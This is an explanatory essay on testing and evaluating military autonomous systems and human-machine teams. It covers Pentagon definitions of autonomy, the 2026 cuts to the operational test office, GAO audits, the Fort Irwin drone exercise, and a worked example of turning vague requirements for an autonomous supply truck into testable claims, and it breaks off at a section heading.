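# Testing autonomous systems and human-machine teams when the technology moves faster than the tests

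## What is being tested and where the worry about a gap began

Test and evaluation means finding out what a system does before people depend on it. Testers collect data about the system under stated conditions, and evaluators judge those data against stated criteria. Armed forces, aviation regulators and vehicle makers have long done this with machines that a person directs. Autonomous systems, which choose some of their own actions, are harder to test, and so are teams in which people and machines share a task. Developers often build and change such systems faster than testers can show how they will behave in use, and that shortfall is the gap. Most of the public writing on the gap comes from the United States Department of Defense, parts of which now use the name Department of War. Writers there have used the idea to make two rather different complaints.

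### Automation, autonomy and AI

In the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), a working group on testing autonomy distinguished automation from autonomy by what the designers had foreseen. An automated system runs with little or no operator involvement but performs only the specific actions its designers gave it, like a drone that flies through a list of map points. An autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment. A hypothetical self-driving supply truck is automated if it follows a painted line and stops whenever something blocks its path, but autonomous if it meets a fallen tree, judges that the verge will bear its weight and drives around.

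The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had defined autonomy differently three years earlier. According to the Federation of American Scientists, in *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, the board took autonomy to mean automating a particular function within programmed limits. The difference matters for testing because a tester can list and probe limits that somebody wrote down, but can't list situations that nobody anticipated.

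The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a third definition, in which autonomy means delegating a task to a machine that can carry it out without external control. Under this definition, a truck that runs on elaborate hand-written rules and one that learned from data both count as autonomous. This is probably the most useful of the three definitions for planning a test, because it directs attention to what the person has handed over, but the 2015 definition better explains why the test is hard.

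Artificial intelligence is one way to do the delegated task. The guidebook illustrates this with a hypothetical ground vehicle. A machine-learning component interprets the camera images, a route planner may use complex rules without any learning, and a third component combines their outputs to decide on braking and steering. Testers can examine each part alone, but they also have to test the whole vehicle because some interactions arise only there. The vehicle's degree of autonomy also varies during a trip. It drives itself on a clear road, but when it detects a construction crew, it pulls over and signals a remote operator to take it through the one-lane stretch, a handover that needs testing as much as the driving does.

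### People and machines as one thing to test

The US Army uses the term "human-machine integration" for units that combine soldiers with robotic and autonomous vehicles. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes the Army's first such platoon, an experimental unit of 18 infantry soldiers with armed ground robots, robotic dogs and several kinds of drone. Operators steered many of these machines by remote control, so a human-machine team does not need much autonomy. The ground robots were meant to go ahead of the troops and draw the enemy's first fire, but in exercises soldiers from the lead rifle platoon often engaged before the robots could do so.

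The robot operators had become proficient with their equipment in about a week. The riflemen who fired early belonged to a different platoon, so a test of the robots with their own operators would have missed the problem. Each machine can work as designed while the team fails to do what the commander wanted. Young and Winstead don't count how often riflemen fired early, but their account is otherwise enthusiastic, which makes the admission more believable.

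Much of what can go wrong in such a team comes from misunderstanding between person and machine, in either direction. On the human side, people need to know what the machine will do. The operator of the example truck needs to know that it will stop for a man with a flag, and a mechanic needs to know whether it might move while he is underneath it. The 2025 guidebook requires tests to address how well the system can be understood by operators, maintainers, programmers, commanders, teammates and test staff, each of whom needs different information from it.

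In the other direction, the machine relies on an estimate of what the person knows, intends or can handle. When the truck pulls over and calls for help, its software may rely on the remote operator watching, having seen the road crew and not already steering two other trucks. The estimate may come from elaborate sensing, or it may just be a designer's fixed assumption that somebody will respond within ten seconds. Either can be wrong, and a trial with an alert engineer at the remote desk will not reveal the error.

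The 2015 working group quoted the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, as saying that evaluators in twentieth-century civil aviation could assess aircraft and crew separately because the crew supplied nearly all the intelligence in the system. When software and pilot share that intelligence, testing each separately misses how they work together. The working group added that certifiers often count on an operator to compensate for a machine's brittleness, its tendency to fail outside the conditions it was built for. An operator who has only intermittent contact with the machine cannot do that reliably.

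The guidebook also separates trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a person's attitude and varies from one person to the next, while trustworthiness is a property of the system that testers can measure more objectively. An operator may trust a bad truck or distrust a good one. Testers hope to see appropriate reliance, in which the operator accepts the machine's output when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong.

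### From developmental testing to fielding

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, such as whether the example truck stops within the distance stated in its contract. Validation checks whether the system does what its users need, such as whether a supply unit can use the truck to move its loads forward. A truck may pass verification but fail validation if its contract set the wrong requirements.

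The other pair is developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and measure progress. For example, they might put a dummy pedestrian on a closed track, discover that the camera misses it in low sun, and change the software. In operational testing, typical users run the system under realistic conditions. An ordinary transport unit might make deliveries at night, in rain, with radio interference. Fielding comes next, when an authority releases the truck to its actual users. The release covers an operating envelope, the stated conditions and tasks the authority has approved, such as driving on gravel roads in daylight below 40 kilometres an hour.

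Even when a system tests well, officials must still decide whether to field it. According to the 2015 working group, test results are evidence for the officials who accept operational risk and grant authority to operate.

In that traditional sequence, each stage ends before the next begins. Under the 2025 guidebook, testers should instead treat the stages as overlapping and continuous, starting when requirements are written and carrying on after acceptance, because software teams now release small changes often while hardware changes more slowly. The example truck might keep the same brakes for years but receive new driving software every month, so the truck on the road would no longer be quite the same system that passed the operational test.

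### "Technology Horizons" and the problem of too many states

The U.S. Air Force's *Technology Horizons* (2010) is the best-known early statement of the worry that testing was lagging behind technology. Werner Dahm, then the service's chief scientist, led the nine-month study of which technologies the Air Force should pursue up to 2030. Its main theme was that far greater use of autonomy could increase capability and save manpower. The obstacle was certification, or formal approval for use. Engineers could already build highly autonomous systems, but only relatively low levels of autonomy could be certified.

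The argument is that testers can try only a negligible fraction of the near-infinite number of input states a highly adaptive system can face. Nobody could therefore verify such a system with the methods of 2010, and because certification depends on verification and validation, nobody could certify it except for fairly trivial uses.

If only twenty conditions matter to the example truck and each is either present or absent, such as rain or a pedestrian, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Testing one combination a minute around the clock would take two years. With forty conditions there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and testing them at the same pace would take some two million years. Real conditions also vary in degree and occur in sequences. The 2015 working group pointed out that an autonomous system's decisions may depend on what happened earlier, so testers face many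 situations over time as well as the present one. Other people and machines also react to the system's choices, which multiplies the possibilities again.

There are too many possible states to test them all, but examiners cannot test a human driver in every situation either, and they still license drivers based on a sample. The value of a sample depends on how far a tester can generalise from the states she has tried to the ones in between. With a wing or a brake, similar conditions usually produce similar results because of the physics, but with adaptive software, a small change in the scene can produce a quite different decision. This seems a stronger reason for concern than the number of states, though careful sampling and limits on what the software may do could help.

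Dahm told a conference that the ability to verify and validate autonomous systems was "what we don't have today", and that he would spend any extra research money on it first, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. *Technology Horizons* estimated that developing this ability would take a decade or more. It also warned that, because building autonomous systems is easy compared with developing ways to certify them, an adversary who does not insist on certification could field them first.

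Dahm's office also argued that human capacities were falling behind the volume of data and the speed of decisions, and that by 2030 people would be the weakest component in a wide array of systems. It proposed coupling humans and machines much more closely. Outcomes would then depend more on the interaction between them, which was the least developed area of testing.

### The workshops and the guidebook

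*Autonomous Systems*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, reports that the Pentagon's developmental test office sponsored a first workshop in 2015 to identify the challenges of testing autonomous systems, and further workshops in 2019 and 2022 to gather lessons and good practice. The 2025 guidebook, which grew out of the same effort, lists thirteen specific challenges and two overarching ones.

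The test office had scheduled the guidebook for 2024, but the published version is dated September 2025. It offers non-binding advice, mainly to independent government test teams, and describes itself as a snapshot that its sponsors expect to revise often. Fifteen years after Dahm called for closer coupling, the guidebook states that the department's models and measures of human-autonomy teaming "are not yet comprehensive or mature".

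The guidebook covers only integrated military systems that act physically, on the ground, in water, in the air or in space. It leaves out simple automatic systems, the automation of single tasks in machines that people operate, commercial systems with no military purpose, and decision aids that do not physically act. Leaving out decision aids is a major exclusion, because when a program recommends a target or a route to an officer, the result depends on whether the officer relies on it appropriately. AI agents that work only in software are also outside the guidebook's scope.

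### Two meanings of the gap

The complaint in 2010 was that capability stayed out of service because nobody could verify it. In this sense, the harm is lost usefulness, and the fault lies in the approval process or the science behind it. *Technology Horizons* and Dahm's remarks express this concern. So does the brief for the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), whose members were to find ways to use autonomy "more aggressively" and remove systemic barriers. The Board returned to the theme in its 2016 summer study and recommended ways to deliver autonomous capabilities to missions faster.

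The later worry is the reverse, that capability goes into service before anyone has verified it, which puts the people who use the system or stand near it at risk. The same 2012 report had already raised this worry. In the passage that the 2015 working group quoted, the board observed that autonomy already in the field had "by-passed the formal test process" under the pressure of recent wars. *Unmanned systems missions uncoordinated hindered by design* (ClearanceJobs, 2012) also highlighted the board's finding that urgent deployment without adequate resources and training had caused operational trouble.

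The working group presented the 2010 and 2012 complaints in consecutive sentences, as examples of a single challenge. Its own proposals are closer to the first meaning. It wanted ways to confine adaptive software so that units could deploy higher levels of autonomy without exhaustive testing, and it feared that badly defined safety arguments would slow deployment.

Both complaints can be true, because certification delays only the systems that go through it. A slow formal process gives a commander with an urgent need a reason to bypass it, as does the fear of a less scrupulous adversary. The 2025 guidebook is concerned with both complaints. It aims to help the department employ trustworthy systems, and it warns that black-box components leave performance unknown in scenarios nobody has tested. Frequent updates can also cause the second kind of gap, less visibly, when a system passes its tests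 properly and then changes.

The evidence for the two meanings also differs. Failures in the field leave wreckage and reports, but nobody records the deliveries that an unapproved truck would have made, so it is easy to claim that excessive caution does harm but hard to measure how much. The executive summary of *Technology Horizons* based its argument on the size of the state space and did not name any programmes that certifiers had rejected.

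The remedies can be opposite. When verification holds back a useful system, a fielding authority may look for better test methods or approve a smaller operating envelope. The authority may have to restrict or withdraw an unverified system that is already in use until there is enough evidence. One programme can need both kinds of remedy at once, as when certifiers refuse to approve the example truck for night driving while an urgent order sends it out by day with software that no operational tester has seen.

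## Checking whether testing has fallen behind

A fielding authority that lacks evidence about a system needs to know why the evidence is missing before choosing a remedy. Nobody may yet have a valid way to test the system. Testers may have a valid method but too few people, ranges or weeks to apply it. Or the system may do less than its maker claims, in which case some of the untested autonomy does not exist yet and testing is less far behind than it looks. A bigger test range helps a programme that is waiting for range time, but it will not supply a missing test method or extend a drone's battery life.

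### Telling the three causes apart

The check works best on one function and one software version at a time, such as the example truck's ability to drive itself around an obstacle at night. Judging the whole truck, or military AI in general, would combine functions that are in very different states.

It makes sense to check maturity first, because that is usually cheapest and nobody can test a judgement that the truck does not yet make. Ordinary users should run the truck in the conditions it was bought for, without help from the maker's engineers. The logs will show how many hours it drove itself, how often the remote operator took over and how far it got on a full charge. If the crew switched off the night-driving mode for most of the trial, the technology is less mature than labelled. The buyer can then pay for more development, or approve the truck as a remote-controlled vehicle and test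 it as one. The buyer should interpret a bad result with care, since a crew with two hours of training can get poor results from a sound machine.

If the function works, the next question is whether anyone knows how to test it. Testers have a method only if, given unlimited staff, money and track time, they could describe a trial, a pass mark and a reason to expect similar results in conditions they had not tried. They can do this for braking distance, but perhaps not for the truck's choices among obstacles it has never encountered. Other signs of a missing method are competent test teams who disagree about what would settle the question, trial scores that fail to predict performance in use, and a simulator that nobody has managed to check against real driving. A method can also stop being informative, as happens when AI models solve nearly every task in a benchmark. The remedy is research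 rather than more testers, who would only produce more results that nobody can interpret. In the meantime, the system should have a smaller operating envelope.

If a test method exists, the remaining possible cause is a lack of capacity. An investigator can compare the planned trials with those that took place, and look for vacant posts, queues for ranges, missing targets and evaluators working outside their field. The most convincing evidence is that similar systems were examined more closely when the test team was larger. If capacity is the problem, more staff, more ranges or a slower buying schedule should help.

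Missing capacity and a missing method can be hard to tell apart when a programme can't run enough trials. The programme lacks capacity if it needs more trials than it can afford, but it needs a different method if nobody could ever run that many. Testing can also fall behind for all three reasons at once in a single programme. A rough cross-check is to ask what the testers would do with the money if their budget doubled tomorrow.

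### How fast the Pentagon is buying

Fast purchasing makes each of these problems matter more, though it does not cause any of them by itself. The Pentagon requested more than $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for 2027, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which summarised a report in The Guardian. The request would raise the programme's funding more than a hundredfold. The group is a new office that absorbed an earlier effort to buy cheap drones for a possible conflict in the Pacific.

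The sum is a request, and Congress may grant less. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate panel that handles defence spending, said lawmakers still had to settle the overall totals for 2027, according to a news item alongside Defense Daily's *DoD Creates Innovation Cell Focused On Long-Range Kill Chain Solutions*. The budget overview covers remotely operated systems as well as autonomous ones, and it was unclear how much would be spent on existing products rather than new development. The figure is therefore a better measure of the Pentagon's ambition than of how much untested autonomy is on the way.

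Part of the money is for the Drone Dominance Program, which buys small drones in bulk. NAE's *U.S. Army Drone Dominance Vision Meets Reality In Training Exercises* gives the program's target as more than 340,000 aircraft by the end of 2027. The amount of testing needed depends more on how many designs the Pentagon buys, and how often their makers change the software, than on the number of aircraft. For example, 340,000 copies of one design would need one thorough design test plus checks on manufacturing quality.

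The department's organisation is changing quickly too. According to ExecutiveGov's *Travis Metz Named DIU Acting Director*, its head, Pete Hegseth, has put nearly all drone and counter-drone programmes under one manager, who is also to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027.

### The cuts at the operational test office

The evidence for a shortage of capacity is the most detailed, because auditors have counted the staff. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently oversees operational testing. The armed services run the tests, and DOT&E approves the plans for major programmes, judges whether the testing was adequate and reports to Congress.

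On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions the law did not require and to reduce its workforce. The order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026). The report's appendix breaks down the authorised posts as follows:

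| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The table's starting total is 89, well short of the 126 in the press accounts. The table is arranged by the areas that survived the reorganisation, so it may leave out posts from the two directorates that were abolished, but this is a guess. The recovery since June 2025 has been uneven. Cyber assessment regained nearly all its posts, while land warfare, which presumably covers most ground robots and many of the Army's small drones, had 5 of its original 19.

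The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, but published accounts disagree about how many remain. GAO lists 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025, a net drop of 92, after four years in which the total had stayed between 237 and 266. Breaking Defense reported that the office oversaw 173 programmes in May 2025 and then removed 90, which would leave 83. But 173 plus 90 is 263, almost exactly the 2024 total, so 173 is very probably the number that remained after the removals. The other two programmes in GAO's net drop may have left the list before Hegseth's order.

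Even 92 is too high a measure of lost scrutiny. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, some because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because DOT&E decided they no longer needed oversight. Only the last group could reflect a lack of staff, and the published totals do not count it separately.

Oversight of the fastest programmes was even more limited. Military Times reported that by February 2026 the oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active efforts in the "middle tier of acquisition", a route that lets the services skip some of the usual buying steps. Yet DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to widen its oversight of such efforts. DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programmes, worried that the services could use the route to avoid tests that the law otherwise requires.

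The ratio is striking, but we would need the equivalent figure from before May 2025 to tell how much of the shortfall came from the cuts. The number may have been low even without them, because middle-tier efforts fall outside the office's formal mandate. A programme that DOT&E does not oversee may still receive good tests from its own service, but it loses a reviewer who does not answer to the service buying the weapon.

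### Did the cuts remove only duplication?

Hegseth based the cuts on an internal review that, he wrote, had identified "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". He expected to save $300 million a year and get the best systems to troops faster. In November 2025 he described the tradeoff more openly, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The idea is that a soldier may be safer with an imperfect weapon now than with a well-tested one that arrives too late.

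GAO found that the remaining staff could not carry on much as before, which suggests that the lost functions were not duplicates. Action officers had more programmes to follow, programmes in fields they did not know, or both. The halt to a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. The number of authorised posts has since risen by half from its low point, which suggests that the first cut went too deep. DOT&E itself planned to study what expertise the wider testing workforce had lost, a further sign that the posts had not been redundant.

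The evidence has limits. GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes, and much of the testimony about harm came from action officers who had watched colleagues lose their jobs. The auditors found a higher risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls, but Military Times noted that they had not confirmed a case. The lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance so soon after the cuts, because auditors cannot count shortfalls that nobody has documented. Congress told DOT&E to report on the effects within 60 days of the 2026 spending law, but the office had not done so by May 2026.

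The claim that cutting test oversight speeds up programmes depends on what was slowing them down, because cutting oversight does nothing about an engine or a sensor that is not ready. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), programmes often start with optimistic assumptions, and managers then blame testing for the delay when it exposes faults. The expected wait for a first usable capability averaged about 12 years across 79 major programmes, up from 10 years in 2019. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 18 of the 40 programmes that joined the middle tier between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies.

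These reports do not measure how many months DOT&E's reviews added to a typical programme, so Hegseth may be right about some programmes. But immature technology looks like the larger cause of delay, and the department has accepted GAO's recommendation to start rapid programmes with mature technologies or develop the immature parts separately.

### Missing ranges, missing models and missing rules

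Staff are only part of test capacity. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its fiscal 2025 annual report, lists what the office thinks the Pentagon's test sites lack. The open-air ranges are too small for modern weapons, and they need more jammers and radar emitters to imitate a crowded battlefield. For unmanned systems, the office wants safe spaces where several machines can operate together, with radio frequencies set aside for them and instruments to record how they affect a mission. It also wants more people who can integrate software and analyse data from AI-enabled systems.

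Most of this is equipment and labour that money can buy, which suggests that the problem is a lack of capacity. DOT&E has an interest in larger test budgets, but some items are specific enough to check. Recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships, for example, had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated for operational testing.

The request for a "synthetic range" is harder to classify. DOT&E asks for a facility where testers could run an autonomous system's real hardware and software in a simulated battlefield. Engineers know how to build one, but it is less clear whether its results would predict how adaptive software behaves in scenes that nobody has simulated, and a budget increase would not settle that question. DOT&E also reports that rival powers develop weapons faster than anyone develops validated, high-fidelity models, so a simulation may be out of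 date before testers can trust it.

There are clearer signs of a missing method in human-machine teams, where the Pentagon says its measures are still immature. David Petraeus, the retired general and former CIA director, has pointed out that the United States has no doctrine for using autonomous formations such as drone swarms, Antena 3 reported. Operational testers are supposed to recreate typical use, but they can't do that if no commander has decided how a unit should use a swarm, however many test ranges they have.

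Sometimes a good method exists but no rule requires a programme to use it. In its December 2025 review, GAO compared Pentagon testing policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, keeping a digital twin (a computer model of the product that engineers update as the real one changes) and collecting user feedback throughout. The policies for software and urgent needs included some of these practices, but those for major weapons and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not.

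GAO examined only binding policy, so the 2025 guidebook's advice to test continuously would not have changed its conclusion. The department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one. Hegseth's overhaul of weapons buying in November 2025 came after GAO had sent its draft to the department, so the review did not assess it. His memorandum directs officials to modernise test infrastructure but also to reduce test oversight, which may have opposite effects on testing capacity.

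### Ten AI projects

In October 2026, GAO published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations, according to an NPR story on KIOS, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Those teams had at least looked for risks, so the result isn't necessarily a bad sign.

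More troubling, three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Software changes after testing, and without monitoring, a soldier may be the first to notice a new fault. Four officials also said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six principles for responsible AI, which date from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so ten answers show that such lapses occur but not how common they are.

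Limited capacity is part of the explanation here too. The division that helps projects apply the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to hire while the parent office was being restructured.

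The shortage also looks partly deliberate. In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth said that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to address the staffing shortage and to give the council a clear charter, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

### What failed at Fort Irwin

The best public evidence on maturity comes from a ten-day U.S. Army exercise in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. The Army tried out drones, AI tools and a new command network against a mock enemy, with more than 9,700 participants, according to its *Project Convergence-Capstone 6*. The Wall Street Journal later published a critical account, which Sky News Arabia summarised in *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*. According to that summary, temperatures reached about 43°C, a drone made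 by the American company Anduril overheated and had to land, and other drones lost contact with their operators behind hills. A drone from another company, Theiss, had to wait for its battery to charge and then took ten more minutes to get airborne, whereas Ukrainian soldiers can launch one of similar size in under a minute.

Soldiers gave reporters at the site similar accounts. In DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), Sergeant Ramontez Bennett said Anduril's Bolt-M would overheat if it flew too long. Anduril advertises a range of more than 12 miles, but Bennett had flown it less than half that far. The company acknowledged the overheating and said it was speeding up changes to the hardware, software and operating procedures.

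Testers have long known how to look for such faults. They can run a drone in a hot chamber until it fails, time its battery, or fly it behind a ridge and record when the signal drops. The failures at Fort Irwin are therefore weak evidence that the technology has advanced faster than the science of testing. They are better evidence that some products were less mature than advertised, or that nobody had tested them hard enough in the heat beforehand. The exercise also worked as a test, because it let the Army check companies' claims, according to Alex Miller, chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff.

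However, the short flights have more than one explanation. According to Minval, an Azerbaijani outlet that also summarised the Journal's article, soldiers used no more than half of the drones' maximum flight time, to save the batteries and avoid losing them. Soldiers told DefenseScoop that they also had to share the airspace with other aircraft and preferred many short flights to a few long ones. A drone that flew half its advertised range under these conditions may still have been able to fly the full distance.

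Training is another complication. The Army kept the manufacturers out of the training area so that soldiers would have to manage without them, the right condition for judging maturity. But a spokesman for Teledyne, which made another of the drones, said the company had very little time to train the operators, and it became hard to tell user error from a malfunction. Army evaluators compared soldiers' complaints with digital records, but mainly for the command network. For the drones, observers gathered feedback from soldiers, which alone may not show whether the operator or the drone was at fault.

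An earlier exercise at Fort Irwin had similar problems. A unit got four drones into the air instead of 42 because of weak batteries, radio interference and a lack of electrical power, DroneXL (2026) reported. Yet 18 soldiers using those four aircraft accounted for nearly half of all mortar targeting in an eight-day battle. In July, a platoon leader who had lost two armoured vehicles on the first day used a drone to destroy passing enemy vehicles without exposing his men. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division took part, said the command network still needed work but had improved markedly since earlier tests, according to GeekWeek's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*. Commanders want equipment early partly because it can be useful before it is mature.

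These drones were also less autonomous than the publicity suggested. Some could track a target or fly home after losing their signal, and one unit had three drones that a single operator could fly together. But soldiers generally identified targets by watching a video feed and decided for themselves what to strike. Untested machine judgement is mostly not yet a concern for such drones, so a tester can concentrate on heat, range, jamming and how well the operator reads the screen.

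The same may be true of much military AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, found that the US military's systems are mostly narrow tools that help people process data, and that autonomy in physical machines could be harder to spread. The gap is therefore smaller today than you would expect from the spending figures. It could widen quickly, though, because a manufacturer can add autonomy to a drone with a software update, while a new test range or validated simulator takes years to build.

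To fix the immature parts, the Pentagon plans to tighten its requirements and have suppliers deal first with heat, moisture and power consumption, according to Kommersant's *Тяжело в учении, нелегко в бою* (2026). Outsiders may find it difficult to tell whether that works. The Army's evaluators had no results on the command network to share when DefenseScoop asked. That same month, the Pentagon stopped issuing public reports on weapons testing, as Terrill reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The watchdog group POGO has archived the test office's older reports and oversight lists, so researchers can still see how things stood before the cuts, but they will have much less official data on the drones that arrive in 2027.

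## Turning a broad requirement into claims that tests can settle

Even with a working machine and a valid method, testers need a claim that a trial could prove wrong. Requirements documents often contain vaguer statements, such as that a supply truck "operates safely in complex terrain". Two competent test teams could watch the same hundred deliveries and disagree about whether the truck had met this requirement, because one might count a scraped gatepost as unsafe and the other only an injury. The requirement also doesn't specify whether a muddy track is complex terrain, how many accidents would be too many, or how many deliveries the truck must complete.

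### Too broad, too narrow or untestable

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook uses a robot arm to show how engineers end up with such phrases. A team tries to write a requirement that the arm avoid objects in its workspace while it picks up a tool. If the team goes into too much detail, it contradicts itself, because "the arm shall not contact objects" rules out grasping the tool. The team may list the objects to avoid, but no list can include everything that might turn up on the bench, and the requirement would still allow the arm to hit anything not listed. If the team instead strikes out each behaviour as untestable or not specific enough, only a top-level sentence remains, and the designer can't tell what the arm has to do.

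Both mistakes arise because an autonomous machine has to deal with situations that the requirement's writers did not foresee. Requirements for crewed vehicles could omit a great deal because a human driver would infer it. A soldier, for example, knows without being told not to park across the entrance to a field hospital. The guidebook advises writers to state what the machine must achieve, and to specify how only if the method matters too. It also advises them to say which decisions the machine is to make, ask only for the minimum capability needed, and write down the conditions they have assumed.

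*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, argues that AI does not change the basic ingredients of a test. Testers still need tasks, measurable outcomes, the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and a set of trials that supports conclusions across those conditions. To settle a claim, they also need a pass mark. A testable claim therefore states a task, a range of operating conditions, a measure, a pass mark and the confidence that the evidence must reach.

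Even a requirement about a person's attention can be made measurable. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that hands a table leg to a human co-worker. "The person is ready" would be hard to test, so the engineers specified the gaze, hand position and hand pressure that the robot should detect before the handover.

Requirements about what a machine must never do are harder to test. Tate and Sparrow (2018) point out in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* that armies screen and train their infantry but don't try to demonstrate that a soldier will never shoot a civilian. An autonomous weapon's design has to replace that screening and training, and officials may well want evidence that it does. No finite number of trials can show that something will never happen, so officials have to settle for reasonable confidence that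 it is very rare. The requirement therefore has to set a maximum rate.

### The example truck's claims

The example truck carries loads from a depot to forward units, and one remote operator supervises four trucks. The buyer requires that fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions involve a harmful failure. Testers can run 100 missions a week and new software arrives every four weeks, so each release gets at most 400 test missions.

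A mission is one loaded trip. A harmful failure is any event in which the truck injures someone, hits a vehicle or structure, or tips over, whether the software or the operator made the mistake. The operating envelope is mapped gravel and dirt roads, in daylight, in dry weather or light rain, below 40 kilometres an hour, with a working radio link. People, animals and other vehicles may be on the road. The buyer can then replace "operates safely in complex terrain" with five claims, each of which the evidence must support with 95% confidence:

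| Claim | Task and conditions | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Any mission within the envelope | Missions with a harmful failure | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| Delivery | Any mission within the envelope | Loads that arrive within two hours | At least 90% |
| People in the road | A person steps out 30 metres ahead | Encounters in which the truck stops at least 2 metres short | At least 99.9% |
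| Leaving the envelope | Dusk, heavy rain or a lost radio link during a mission | Occasions on which the truck parks safely within a minute | At least 99% |
| Handover | A truck asks for help while the operator supervises three others | Requests to which the operator responds correctly within 30 seconds | At least 95% |

Confidence of 95% requires a test procedure that would pass a truck at or beyond the limit no more than one time in twenty. Meeting that standard for the harm claim takes far more than 400 missions. The delivery claim is there because a truck could meet the harm claim by stopping at every puddle.

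The claims also have to be consistent with each other. A first draft might have required the truck to stop for 99% of people in the road. If someone steps out on one mission in five, a truck that just meets that requirement could still hit a person on one mission in 500, twice the limit in the harm claim.

An average over the whole envelope can hide a condition in which the truck fails much more often. Suppose one mission in a hundred crosses a ford, and the truck tips over in 5% of crossings. The ford then adds only one harmful failure per 2,000 missions, so the truck could still pass. But a unit whose only road crosses the ford would lose a truck on one mission in twenty. The buyer should therefore state how often each important condition is likely to occur, and either write a separate claim for fords or exclude them.

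Excluding conditions makes a claim easier to test, but it helps only if the truck or its operator detects when those conditions arrive. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) suggest warning the user near the edge of the envelope, or designing for a margin beyond the expected conditions. They concede that the edge can be hard to detect and that how to validate an envelope is still an open research question.

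### Observing, orienting, deciding and acting

The five claims describe the truck from outside. Testers can find the narrower claims beneath them by splitting the truck's behaviour into the stages of the OODA loop, a model of decision-making from the American colonel John Boyd. The truck observes through its cameras and other sensors. It orients itself by interpreting their signals, for example by identifying an upright shape as a man with a flag. It then decides what to do and acts through its brakes and steering.

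Splitting the loop shows how a truck can fail even when each part passes. Suppose the specification allows half a second each for observing, orienting and deciding. At 40 kilometres an hour, the truck covers about 11 metres a second, so it travels nearly 17 metres before the brakes engage. If braking takes another 14 metres, the truck needs just over 30 metres to stop, which is too far to avoid the person who stepped out 30 metres ahead. Every component met its limit, but the specification lacked a claim about the total delay. The guidebook warns that delay or noise in one stage can escalate through the rest.

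The stages also help testers diagnose a failure. Tate and Sparrow give the example of a system that sometimes fails to warn its human teammates of a threat. The sensors may have missed it, or the software may have misidentified it, judged it unimportant or wrongly chosen not to report it. The missing warning looks the same in each case, but the remedy differs.

Testers can tell these cases apart only if they can see what happened between the stages. Modern machine-learning software makes that difficult, and a manufacturer may resist extra recording because it could expose trade secrets. Porter and colleagues recommend that systems record their own decision data and that the government secure the rights to it. The buyer of the example truck should ask for this data before signing the contract, when the buyer can still require logs of what each truck detected, how it classified the object and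 which options it evaluated.

The operator goes through her own loop, often at a different speed. Larwood and colleagues draw the two loops side by side and ask what could go wrong wherever information passes between them. In their invented example, an AI recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. The recommendation may change too often or take too long to understand. After a few such episodes, a controller may start to ignore the AI or accept its advice without understanding it. Similarly, the truck might send an accurate request for help that takes the operator 40 seconds to understand. That request would pass a test of the truck's software alone.

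### Starting from the accident

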